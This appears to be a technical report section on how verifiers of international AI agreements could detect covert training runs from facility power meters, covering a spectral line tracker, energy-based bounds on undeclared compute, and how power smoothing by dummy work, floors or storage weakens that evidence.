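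Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cited the power swings in Meta's Llama 3 run as a possible sign of training. They reasoned that power use, network traffic and memory use may all change across many chips at once when a run starts or saves a checkpoint.

They listed this among "speculative differences" between training and inference, and thought an operator could probably disguise it at little cost. They also doubted that a chip's power draw closely follows how much computing it does.

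Scher and Thiergart saw more promise in recording each site's normal behavior. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the site was running permitted work, and record its power draw and network activity. They would return if later readings differed too much from those recordings. The verifier would need to know only what the permitted work looks like, not every form that training might take. However, inspectors would need access again after each major software change, and no one knew how stable the recordings would be over time.

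Baker and colleagues gave the distinction between training and inference only a supporting role. For example, telling the two apart isn't enough to verify compliance with a rule that bans some kinds of training and allows others. They put more weight on compute accounting, which is measuring how much work the chips did and checking that the declared jobs explain nearly all of it.

Starts and checkpoints are also fairly rare. Iterations give a verifier much more data, since the example job runs 300 of them in five minutes.

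### Testing for training at an inference site

Kimpson and colleagues developed a detection method based on this cycle. In their scenario, a facility operator declares that the site's main workload is inference. The verifier has only a power trace from an outside meter and must decide whether the main workload is training instead.

They simulated both possibilities, with the main job accounting for 90% of the computing load's peak power and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs sharing the rest. Training therefore produces weak spectral lines even when the main job is inference, and the method has to detect the much stronger line of a large run. Leaving out the small jobs barely changed the results.

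The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's load model, but Kimpson and colleagues also let the cadence drift, by multiplying it in each iteration by a factor

gᵢ = 1 + 0.98 × (gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + a small random change

The factor drifts randomly away from 1 and slowly returns, which imitates slowdowns that last for many iterations. If the example job sped up to 1.1 Hz and no further random changes followed, it would still be running at about 1.04 Hz after 50 iterations.

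Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made their simulated inference noisy. It drew half of its peak power on average and fluctuated at random by about 40% of peak power, at frequencies between 0.1 and 4 Hz. A new prompt added a short pulse about every 12 seconds. Within the range of frequencies they searched, inference fluctuated more strongly than training, but its spectrum had no narrow peak.

The simulated meter takes 20 readings per second, and each trace lasts five minutes. The meter's random error has a standard deviation of 4 watts on a load that peaks at about 1,100 watts. Scaled up to the example job, that error would be roughly 0.4 MW.

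### How the tracker follows a moving line

A simple test looks for a tall peak at one frequency. If the frequency of the power swings drifts, the signal's energy spreads over many frequencies and the peak shrinks. To track a drifting frequency, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

The tracker divides the five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. It then calculates the contrast of each frequency:

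L = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in this frame)

A contrast of 0 is typical for the frame, and a contrast of 3 means the signal is about 20 times as strong as the median. The tracker compares frequencies only within the same frame, so a general rise in the site's power doesn't look like a line.

Finally, the tracker looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of the best path is

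V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame *j*, and λ is the penalty for moving to a neighboring frequency, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. The score is the average contrast along the path, minus a penalty for each change of frequency.

Suppose the example job's iteration rate rises from 1 to 1.0625 Hz halfway through a short trace. The contrasts in four frames might be as follows.

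| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.0625 Hz | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

A path that stays at 1 Hz has a total of 6.6 over the four frames, so its score is 6.6 / 4 = 1.65. A path that stays at 1.0625 Hz has a total of 7.3 and a score of 1.83. The best path changes frequency after the second frame. Its values add up to 3.0 + 2.8 + 3.1 + 2.9 = 11.8, and subtracting the penalty of 1 for the change gives a score of 10.8 / 4 = 2.70.

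The penalty keeps the tracker from following noise. A detour to a neighboring frequency for a single frame adds a penalty of 2, 1 for each move, so the tracker takes it only if the contrast there is more than 2 higher. Following a steady drift adds little penalty, because each step adds only 1 and the path doesn't have to move back.

The tracker always finds the best of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths through 23 frequencies and 36 frames, using fewer than 20,000 comparisons. It does this by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each frame and extending that path to the next frame.

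Even noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold score. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91, which only 1% of simulated inference traces exceeded. One inference trace they plotted scored 0.73.

### How often it worked

The tracker detected at least 96% of the five-minute training traces at every level of drift. The table compares it with the better of two tests that assume a fixed frequency.

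| Standard deviation of the cadence drift | Tracker | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 Hz | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 Hz | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The tracker's detection rate was still 0.99 with a drift of 0.8 Hz and fell to 0.96 at 1.5 Hz, which is far more drift than an ordinary run would show. For the example job, a drift of 0.1 Hz is a 10% change in speed, and real slowdowns can be larger. At 0.1 Hz, the fixed-frequency test would already miss about four in ten traces.

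Kimpson and colleagues also calculated that a nearly ideal test, given the exact average spectra of the simulated training and inference, would detect every trace. The tracker therefore had little room to improve.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The threshold misclassified two of 200 inference traces as training, and with so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

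Even with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, a verifier couldn't act on one alarm alone. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site running only inference would set off about three false alarms a day. If one site in a hundred were secretly training, an alarm from one randomly chosen window would be correct only about half the time.

The verifier can combine many windows instead. Kimpson and colleagues compared each window's score with 5,000 simulated inference windows and calculated *p*, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They turned this into a factor

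e = 1 / (2 × √p)

and multiplied the factors from successive windows. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. A typical inference window has a *p* of about 0.5 and a factor of 0.7, which lowers the product. A window that scores above all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, this test gave three false alarms.

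In the simulations, deliberate attempts to hide training substantially weakened detection only at a large cost in training efficiency.

### What the meter has to record

The meter must take at least two readings per second, and each reading must average over no more than half a second. With 2, 5, 10 or 20 readings per second, the tracker detected nearly all training traces. With one per second it detected only a third of them, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

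A meter that takes two readings per second records a 1.3 Hz cadence as 0.7 Hz. This has little effect on the tracker, which only has to find a line somewhere in its range. But many meters filter out frequencies they can't record correctly, which would remove the 1.3 Hz line. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the full range up to 1.7 Hz.

Averaging weakens the cycle in a different way. If each reading is the average over the previous τ seconds, a wave of frequency *f* shrinks to

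|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

of its original size. The next table applies this to the 1 Hz wave of the example job and gives the detection rates for simulated runs with cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz.

| Averaging time | Amplitude of the 1 Hz wave | Detection rate at 20 readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 MW | Nearly 1.00 |
| 0.5 s | 9.9 MW | 0.94 |
| 1 s | 0 MW | 0.32 |

An average over one second always contains one complete iteration of the example job, so every reading is 91 MW and taking more readings doesn't help. Runs with slower or faster iterations still cause some variation in the readings, which is why detection doesn't fall to zero. For instance, a 0.6 Hz swing keeps half its size after averaging.

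These are modest requirements. Billing meters are far too slow, but the continuous recorders that grid companies use take readings often enough.

The search range is a more serious restriction, because some large jobs have a cadence below 0.3 Hz. Epoch AI's 23-site design, at 0.2 Hz, would fall outside it. The production job that Choukse and colleagues recorded has spectral lines only 0.045 Hz apart, closer together than the tracker's frequencies are, so the lines might blur together instead of standing out. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the tracker would then be slower to follow a drifting cadence.

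### A regular cycle is not proof of training

The tracker detects a regular schedule, whatever causes it. To find out how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that resemble training but don't produce a trained model. They tested three classifiers that used more than the tracker's score, combining several features of each trace, such as the shape of the cycle and the strength of the signal at multiples of the cycle's frequency. All three perfectly separated training from the study's ordinary inference, but they also flagged nearly all of the loads that only resembled training.

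| Load | Share flagged as training |
|---|---|
| Complete training steps whose updates the program discards | 100% |
| Gradient calculations without an update | 97–100% |
| A non-AI program with a similar cycle | 100% |
| A power controller that switches back and forth at 0.4 Hz | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive in regular waves | 100% |

If two loads produce the same power trace, no method that uses only the trace can tell them apart, so a better classifier wouldn't help. The meter records only the pattern of power use over time, not whether a model's parameters are changing, as they do in training.

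Some of these loads could appear even if a site's operator is honest. Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single A100, caused by the chip's power management. This fluctuation should matter less in a large facility, because the controllers on different chips act independently and their fluctuations mostly cancel. Large batches of offline inference are a greater concern, since a scheduler could release them at regular intervals across many servers.

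Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of known false spectral lines from their instruments. A verifier could keep a similar list for each facility, but would need access to the site to find out what causes each line.

An agreement may also permit some training, such as fine-tuning or small runs. The tracker could then find a real training line at a site that is obeying the rules, and the verifier would have to work out which job produced the line and how large that job was.

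### How far can simulations be trusted?

All the traces in these detection tests came from a computer model, and no one has yet tested the tracker on a meter at a large training site. The simulated training uses Ko and Zhu's mild 30% dip, and a deeper dip would give a stronger line. But the model also leaves out the overlapping communication and staggered pipelines that soften the cycle in real jobs.

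The threshold depends on the inference model, which has weaker support. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) includes a measured trace of an H100 serving a small Llama model, in which power rises when requests arrive and falls when they finish. This fits the assumption that inference power follows user requests instead of a fixed clock. But the test averaged only one request every four seconds, so it doesn't show how thousands of busy servers behave together.

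A real verifier would set the threshold from power recordings of the facility itself, taken when no large training run was active. Those recordings would have to be reliable, because if they included training, later training could look normal.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training, inference and non-AI work on single GPUs with 97% accuracy, using an outside probe that took 10 million readings per second. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also studied single GPUs and flagged at least 99.9% of training windows using a model trained only on the declared work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU types with one reading per second, but their readings came from the chips' own sensors,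 which a verifier would have to trust.

### Why total energy says little about the amount of computing

Many proposed rules depend on the size of a training run, measured by its number of arithmetic operations. For example, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to estimate the total from electricity meter readings.

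Baker and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to do this, because chips can use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed. One of their alternatives is to count the hours for which chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have needed:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization)

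Suppose 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If the operator declares 10²⁶ operations and the best achievable utilization is 50%, the declared work accounts for 56 million chip-hours and leaves 16 million unexplained. At 40% utilization, it accounts for 69 million and leaves fewer than 3 million. A modest disagreement about achievable utilization could therefore determine whether the site looks suspicious.

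Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work the total energy can rule out. They write the energy as

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, *r* is the energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy for everything else, such as keeping an idle chip switched on. The verifier knows E but has to estimate C without knowing *r* exactly.

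On an A100, *r* varied from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The precision with which the chip stored numbers changed *r* by a factor of 13.5, and the values of those numbers changed it by a factor of 1.9. One kilowatt-hour of energy for computing could therefore be enough for anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Checking the number format narrows this range considerably. For declared work with 16-bit numbers, *r* was between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues then calculated β, the largest amount of undeclared work that the meter couldn't exclude, as a fraction of everything the chip could do in its declared format. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of that capacity, their measurements give approximately

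β = the smaller of (2.14 × *h* + 0.26) and 2 × (1 − *h*)

The first expression is the energy limit. More declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's overhead. The second expression is the time limit, because undeclared work has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. The factor of 2 allows for 8-bit operations, which the chip can perform twice as fast.

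The two limits meet when *h* is about 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the chip's full declared capacity. This bound is cautious because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at once. In a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. The true worst case for this setup therefore lies between 41% and 116% of capacity.

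A more accurate meter wouldn't lower the bound, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. The verifier needs other information.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added step by step | Largest undeclared work |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work uses when the verifier runs it again | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model computations in the study | 0.071 |
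| The chip was already loaded with work, so a cold chip's low overhead doesn't apply | 0.059 |

Lowering the bound from 1.16 to 0.34 requires knowing the chips' clock speed, which affects the energy used per operation. Verifiers cannot yet measure clock speed reliably from outside, and without it the bound stays near 1. The 0.34 figure also holds only if the verifier's hardware behaves almost exactly like the operator's. Lowering the bound to 0.071 requires an assumption about what kind of work someone might conceal, and no meter can confirm that assumption.

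The measurements came from individual A100s and their built-in energy counters. A facility meter would also record cooling and power-conversion losses, which would add to the uncertainty, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the bound to a whole site. If the lowest figure, 0.059, applied to a facility with 100,000 chips, it would still equal the full capacity of 5,900 of them. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as using thousands of chips for several months, so even the tightest bound could allow an undeclared project of that size.

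## What does power smoothing do to the evidence?

Power smoothing weakens the regular cycle that a verifier would look for, but the method determines where. Dummy work and power floors change how much power the chips draw, so the cycle is weaker at every meter on the site. Storage leaves the chips' cycle intact and removes it only from the supply between the storage and the grid, so a meter between the storage and the chips would still record it.

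### What is left at each meter

When a load alternates between two power levels, the wave at its cadence has the amplitude

(2D / π) × sin(π*d*)

where D is the depth of the dip in megawatts and *d* is the share of each cycle spent at the higher level. For the example job, D is 30 MW and *d* is 0.7, which gives 15.5 MW. A power floor that keeps the job at 90 MW or more cuts D to 10 MW and the line to 5.2 MW.

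The floor leaves a 5.2 MW line however deep the original dips were. If the job's power fell to 20 MW in each exchange instead of 70 MW, the floor would reduce the line from 41 MW to 5.2 MW, removing seven eighths of it, compared with two thirds in the example job.

Dummy work that starts quickly leaves a much smaller signal. Oracle's method reacts within about 5 milliseconds, so each dip would last roughly that long before the dummy work filled it. A 30 MW dip of that length, repeated once a second, produces a 1 Hz line of only 0.3 MW.

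The table shows how many megawatts of the 1 Hz line would remain in the example job. Most of the figures are calculations because few of these methods have published measurements on a large training job.

| Method | At the chips | Outside the racks | At the site meter | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | Calculated |
| Dummy work, Oracle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Reasoned from the reaction time; GPU power measured on an artificial workload |
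| Dummy work, Ardestani and colleagues | Not published | Not published | No visible pulses | Measured across a data center region |
| Compiler, Gan and Ranganathan | About 8 | About 8 | About 8 | Reasoned from a measured reduction of nearly half |
| Chip floor at 65% | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | Reasoned; floor measured on GB200s |
| Chip floor at 90% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | Reasoned; floor simulated on a production trace |
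| GB300 capacitors | 15.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Reasoned for ideal control; smoothing measured on one rack |
| Rack battery, Jensen and colleagues | 15.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Reasoned; filter measured on a 10 kW prototype |
| Site supercapacitor, You and colleagues | 15.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 | Reasoned from a simulated response time |
| Site battery, You and colleagues | 15.5 | 15.5 | 13 | Reasoned from a simulated response time |

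The plot from Meta's region may use the one-second averages that Meta's racks report. If it does, a 1 Hz cycle would not appear in it even without the dummy work, and the pulses that vanished must have been slower.

Two methods that each leave a clear line when used alone can remove it when combined. With a 90 MW floor, the example job needs only 2.1 MJ of storage per iteration, and the capacitors in its GB300 racks would hold 3.6 MJ, so in theory the racks could draw constant power. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining chip features with rack storage for the grid's sake, so such combinations may become common.

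### Slow cycles survive better

The rack battery of Jensen and colleagues reduces a wave of frequency *f* to

1 / √(1 + (*f* / f_b)²)

of its original size. The cutoff f_b is the permitted ramp rate, as a fraction of rated power per second, divided by 2π. For the prototype's limit of 10% per second, f_b is 0.016 Hz. A 1 Hz wave shrinks 63-fold, but a 0.2 Hz wave, the cadence of Epoch AI's 23-site design, shrinks only 13-fold. The 22-second cycle in the production job that Choukse and colleagues recorded would keep a third of its size.

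Any method that enforces a ramp limit has a similar effect. If a load never changes faster than R megawatts per second, its line at frequency *f* can have an amplitude of at most

2R / (π²*f*)

In an example from Jensen and colleagues, the power of a 40 MW cluster changed by up to 193.7 MW per second, and their filter would limit those changes to 2 MW per second. Under that limit, the cluster's power could have a spectral line of at most 0.4 MW at 1 Hz, but nearly 9 MW at one cycle every 22 seconds. A verifier at a smoothed site should therefore search well below 0.3 Hz, the lower end of the tracker's current range.

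### Why a smaller line may still stand out

Kimpson and colleagues' tracker scores a line by its contrast with the rest of the trace, not its size in megawatts, so the effect of smoothing on the score also depends on how it changes the rest of the trace.

Suppose a line has a contrast of 3.0, and smoothing cuts its amplitude to a third without changing anything else. The line's strength is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so it falls to a ninth. The contrast then falls by ln 9, or 2.2, to 0.8, just below the tracker's threshold of 0.91. If smoothing also cuts the amplitude of all the other fluctuations near the cadence to a third, the contrast stays at 3.0.

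A rack battery is closer to the second case because it filters everything the rack draws. With enough smoothing, though, the meter's own noise becomes the limit. In the simulations, the random fluctuations of a training load were about 1,000 times as strong as the meter's noise within the search range, so smoothing could reduce all amplitudes about 30-fold before the fluctuations fell to the level of that noise. A 63-fold reduction would lower the contrast by about 1.6, and a strong line could still be detectable.

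That estimate is optimistic for a real site. Pumps and fans outside the racks draw power that a rack battery doesn't smooth. If cooling drew 9 MW and varied by 3%, that variation would be about as large as the 0.25 MW left of the training line. The battery also passes a 0.3 Hz wave more than three times as strongly as a 1 Hz wave, so ordinary noise at the low end of the search range could look like a line. The verifier would need to correct for that difference or set a new threshold.

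Dummy work is worse for the verifier. It fills the regular dips in power but does not necessarily remove random differences in power between iterations. If those differences remain, the line shrinks faster than its surroundings.

### Tests of partial smoothing

Two of the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues are directly relevant to smoothing. Both used five-minute traces and a 1% false-alarm rate, as in the tests without smoothing.

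The first test raised the power level during each dip by a fraction of the gap between the dip and the computing phase. The fraction ranged from 0, which leaves the dip unchanged, to 1, which fills it. The tracker detected every training trace at every setting.

This is strong evidence that partial filling leaves enough of a line. For instance, filling two thirds of the example job's dip has the same effect as a 90 MW floor. But the result at or near complete filling is harder to interpret, because a perfectly filled cycle has no line at its cadence.

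Other features of the simulation probably explain those detections. Each iteration kept its own random power level, with a standard deviation of 5%, so a filled run's power still stepped up and down between iterations. These steps are strongest at low frequencies, which could give the tracker a path to follow near 0.3 Hz. The eight small background jobs were also unsmoothed. At a real site, a power floor or dummy work would probably cover those jobs too, and might hold power at a fixed level instead of a new one in each iteration.

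In the second test, a filter between the chips and the meter suppressed a band of frequencies about 0.7 Hz wide. The filter is a rough stand-in for smoothing equipment that works best at one frequency.

| Share removed at the center of the band | Center of the band | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 to 1.2 Hz | At most 0.02 lower than without the filter |
| 90 to 100% | 0.6 Hz | At most 0.02 lower than without the filter |
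| 90% | 0.8 Hz | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.8 Hz | 0.80 |
| 90 to 100% | 1.0 to 1.2 Hz | 0.45 to 0.63 |

Removing half the signal, about as much as Google's compiler did, therefore barely reduced the verifier's detection rate. The lower rates are averages over runs with cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and a run near the edge of that range would keep most of its line. But complete suppression at 1 Hz would remove the example job's main line, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to detecting a job whose cadence matches the filter.

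Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much a more general smoothing filter weakens the line, but they did not measure detection rates with it. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, which they say would erase any sign of training from the readings of a grid-side meter.

### Moving the meter

Storage that flattens the load has to follow the training cycle. In the example job, it alternates between charging at 21 MW and discharging at 9 MW. Its own power flow therefore swings by 30 MW and contains the 15.5 MW line at 1 Hz that is missing from the site meter.

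Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could put a meter either between the storage and the chips, where the load still has its full swing, or on the storage itself.

The wiring at some sites would make either fairly easy. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes a battery and a supercapacitor that share the data center's grid connection but sit on a branch parallel to the computing load. One meter could measure the storage branch and another the computing branch. Any two of the three power flows (grid, storage and computing) give the third, so a third meter would check the other two.

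A meter on the storage has an advantage over one on the whole site because its readings exclude cooling and office equipment. A battery kept for outages should be idle almost all the time, so a steady one-second cycle in its current would need an explanation. The cycle would still show only that something at the site runs on a regular schedule.

The verifier also has to know about all the storage on the site. Smoothing one iteration of the example job takes only 1.75 kilowatt-hours, so the storage could be small, but its power electronics have to be large enough to handle 21 MW. An inspector would do better to look for converters of that rating than for large batteries.

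None of this helps against dummy work or a power floor. Those methods keep the chip itself drawing power during the dips, so a closer power meter records the same smoothed load. Much faster probes beside a single GPU can distinguish training from inference by finer details than the dip, but no published test shows whether they can still do so while dummy work is running.

### Storage inside the racks

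Capacitors inside racks leave the verifier with far fewer places to measure the unsmoothed cycle. In NVIDIA's rack test, the new power supplies made power smoother on the alternating-current side, but the direct-current side, which feeds the chips, showed the same pattern of spikes as with the old supplies. A meter on the cable that enters the rack would therefore miss the unsmoothed cycle, which exists only on the conductors between the power supplies and the chips.

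Metering those conductors at every rack would be a large project. At 72 GPUs per rack, the example job's 55,000 newer chips fill about 764 racks, each with several shelves of power supplies. The sensors would sit inside equipment the operator owns and NVIDIA designed, next to the hardware the operator most wants to protect from spying. Kimpson and colleagues note that the meter would have to be closer to the chips than their method assumes.

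But a verifier could meter only a sample of the racks, because the racks of a synchronous job all follow the same cycle. Each rack in the example job would carry its own 1 Hz line of about 20 kW. If the job used half the racks in a facility, a random sample of seven would miss it less than 1% of the time. If it used a tenth of them, the verifier would need to sample 44 racks for the same confidence. These spot checks still require access to the inside of the racks, and the operator must not know in advance which racks will be chosen.

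Operators choose where to put storage based on engineering and cost, not the needs of verification. Site batteries, such as xAI's in Memphis, would be easier to meter than storage in the racks, but rack storage also protects the site's own equipment, so operators have a reason to prefer it.

### Ramps, stalls and long flat loads

Smoothing for the grid is aimed mainly at fast changes, so slower signs of a large job are more likely to survive.

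The clearest sign of a synchronous job may be a stall, when one failure stops the whole job. At Meta's failure rate, the example job's power would fall by 77 MW about 53 times a day. When a server fails at an inference site, the load falls by only a few kilowatts because the other servers keep working. Repeated drops of most of the load, at irregular times, are therefore evidence of a single synchronous job.

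Storage does not necessarily hide a stall. With the rack battery of Jensen and colleagues, a 30-second stall would still appear as a drop of about 73 MW with rounded edges. Chip features can hide much more. With a 90% floor and a one-minute stop delay, power would fall only to 90 MW during the same stall. Training methods that tolerate failures also make stalls smaller. A visible stall is therefore fairly good evidence of a synchronous job, though the job could be a large scientific simulation, which can stop in the same way as training. The absence of stalls is only weak evidence against a synchronous job.

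The start and end of a run are harder to smooth away. A ramp limit slows the final drop, but the load still ends up 77 MW lower and stays there. A verifier can tell the size and dates of a job from these ramps, but not what kind of work it was, because an inference provider opening a new hall or a cryptocurrency mine shutting down can produce the same changes in load.

Weeks of high, steady power are even weaker evidence of training. Power use from ordinary inference usually rises and falls with its users' daily routine, so a load with no daily cycle is a reason to look more closely. But a cryptocurrency mine also draws steady power, as does an inference service that has more demand than it can meet or a long queue of documents to process.

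Dummy work also makes the energy total less useful. Kimpson and colleagues explain in their study of energy limits that undeclared work can only add energy, so a verifier can object only to a total that is too high. If an operator may use dummy work, the verifier has to allow for that energy too, and the meter records the same energy whether the chips keep their results or discard them. In the example job, the allowance would average 9 MW, about as much as 9,000 H100s draw in training.

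### Disclosed settings

If an operator told the verifier the ramp rates, floors and stop delays it uses to smooth its power, the verifier could calculate how much of a training line should remain after smoothing.

For example, an operator that declares only inference might disclose a 65% floor and no storage. That floor would not change the example job's dips, so a missing line would still be strong evidence that no such job was running. Inference needs little smoothing within each second, and an operator that wanted to show its compliance could leave the relevant features off. Capacitors are harder to leave off because they are part of the power supply.

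The main problem is that the settings come from equipment the operator controls. An administrator can also change them after an inspection or override the active profile. Some outside checks are possible:

- **Grid records.** A verifier could compare the disclosure with the ramp rates and protection settings that grid planners should collect, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Those records describe the site as a whole, though, so they would not reveal the floor on each chip.
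- **Wear.** Oracle puts the life of built-in smoothing features at one to two years, depending on use. If the wear counter on a GB200 fell quickly, the chip had probably filled a great many dips. The counter can't show what caused them, and the verifier would have to trust it.
- **Internal monitoring.** Choukse and colleagues recommend a backup system that watches power throughout the data center, analyzes its frequencies in real time and slows or disconnects equipment if a dangerous oscillation appears. A site with such a system might hold a record of the cycle from before the smoothing. The operator would own that record too, but altering it consistently with the logs of many separate devices would take more effort than changing one setting.

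Disclosure is most useful when it lets the verifier predict something an outside meter can test. If the operator reports a 90% floor and a permitted training job, the verifier can expect a line of about 5 MW. A completely flat trace would then mean that the site has more smoothing than the operator disclosed, or that the job is not running as described.

### How much a flat trace is worth

A verifier can express the strength of a piece of evidence as the ratio of how often it appears at sites that train AI to how often it appears at sites that don't. A ratio above 1 is evidence for training, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

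Suppose the tracker finds a line in 96% of windows at training sites and 1% of windows at other sites. Finding a line then has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.01, or 96. Finding no line has a likelihood ratio of 0.04 / 0.99, or about 0.04, which is strong evidence against training.

Suppose half the training sites flatten their load so well that the line disappears. The tracker then finds a line in only 48% of training windows. Finding a line still favors training, by 48 to 1, but the ratio for finding no line rises to 0.52 / 0.99, or 0.53. The next table also applies these ratios to a site that the verifier initially thinks has a 10% chance of training.

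| Training sites that flatten their load | Ratio if there is a line | Ratio if there is no line | Chance of training after a line | Chance of training after no line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0.04 | 91% | 0.4% |
| Half | 48 | 0.53 | 84% | 5.5% |
| Nine in ten | 9.6 | 0.91 | 52% | 9.2% |

These numbers are illustrative, because the 96% and 1% come from simulations and no one has published the share of sites that flatten their load. But with other values too, smoothing weakens a negative result far more than a positive one. A clear line is still a good reason to inspect a site, even when half of all training sites no longer produce one.

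Watching for longer would do little to strengthen a negative result if some training sites smooth their load. Without smoothing, two independent windows with no line give a ratio of about 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, and a day of such windows would all but rule out a job that the tracker can detect. But a site that smooths its load does so in every window, so if half the training sites do this, the ratio for no line stays near 0.5 however long the verifier watches.

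Unsmoothed inference fluctuates, so an unusually flat trace could be evidence of training, depending on how common smoothing is at other sites. If half of training sites and 5% of other sites had very flat traces, seeing one would multiply the odds that a site is training by 10. If half of the other sites had them too, seeing one would not change the odds.

The second case is becoming more likely. A company that buys GB300 racks gets the capacitors whether it plans to train models or serve them, and NVIDIA advises all data center operators to consider power smoothing because it lets them run more racks on the same supply. Operators may also need smoothing to get a grid connection, since Jensen and colleagues write that some areas may refuse new data centers unless the operators accept strict ramp limits. A busy but perfectly flat load would be worth asking about at an older H100 site with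 no storage and no strict ramp limit, but it has an innocent explanation where smoothing comes with the racks or the grid connection requires it.
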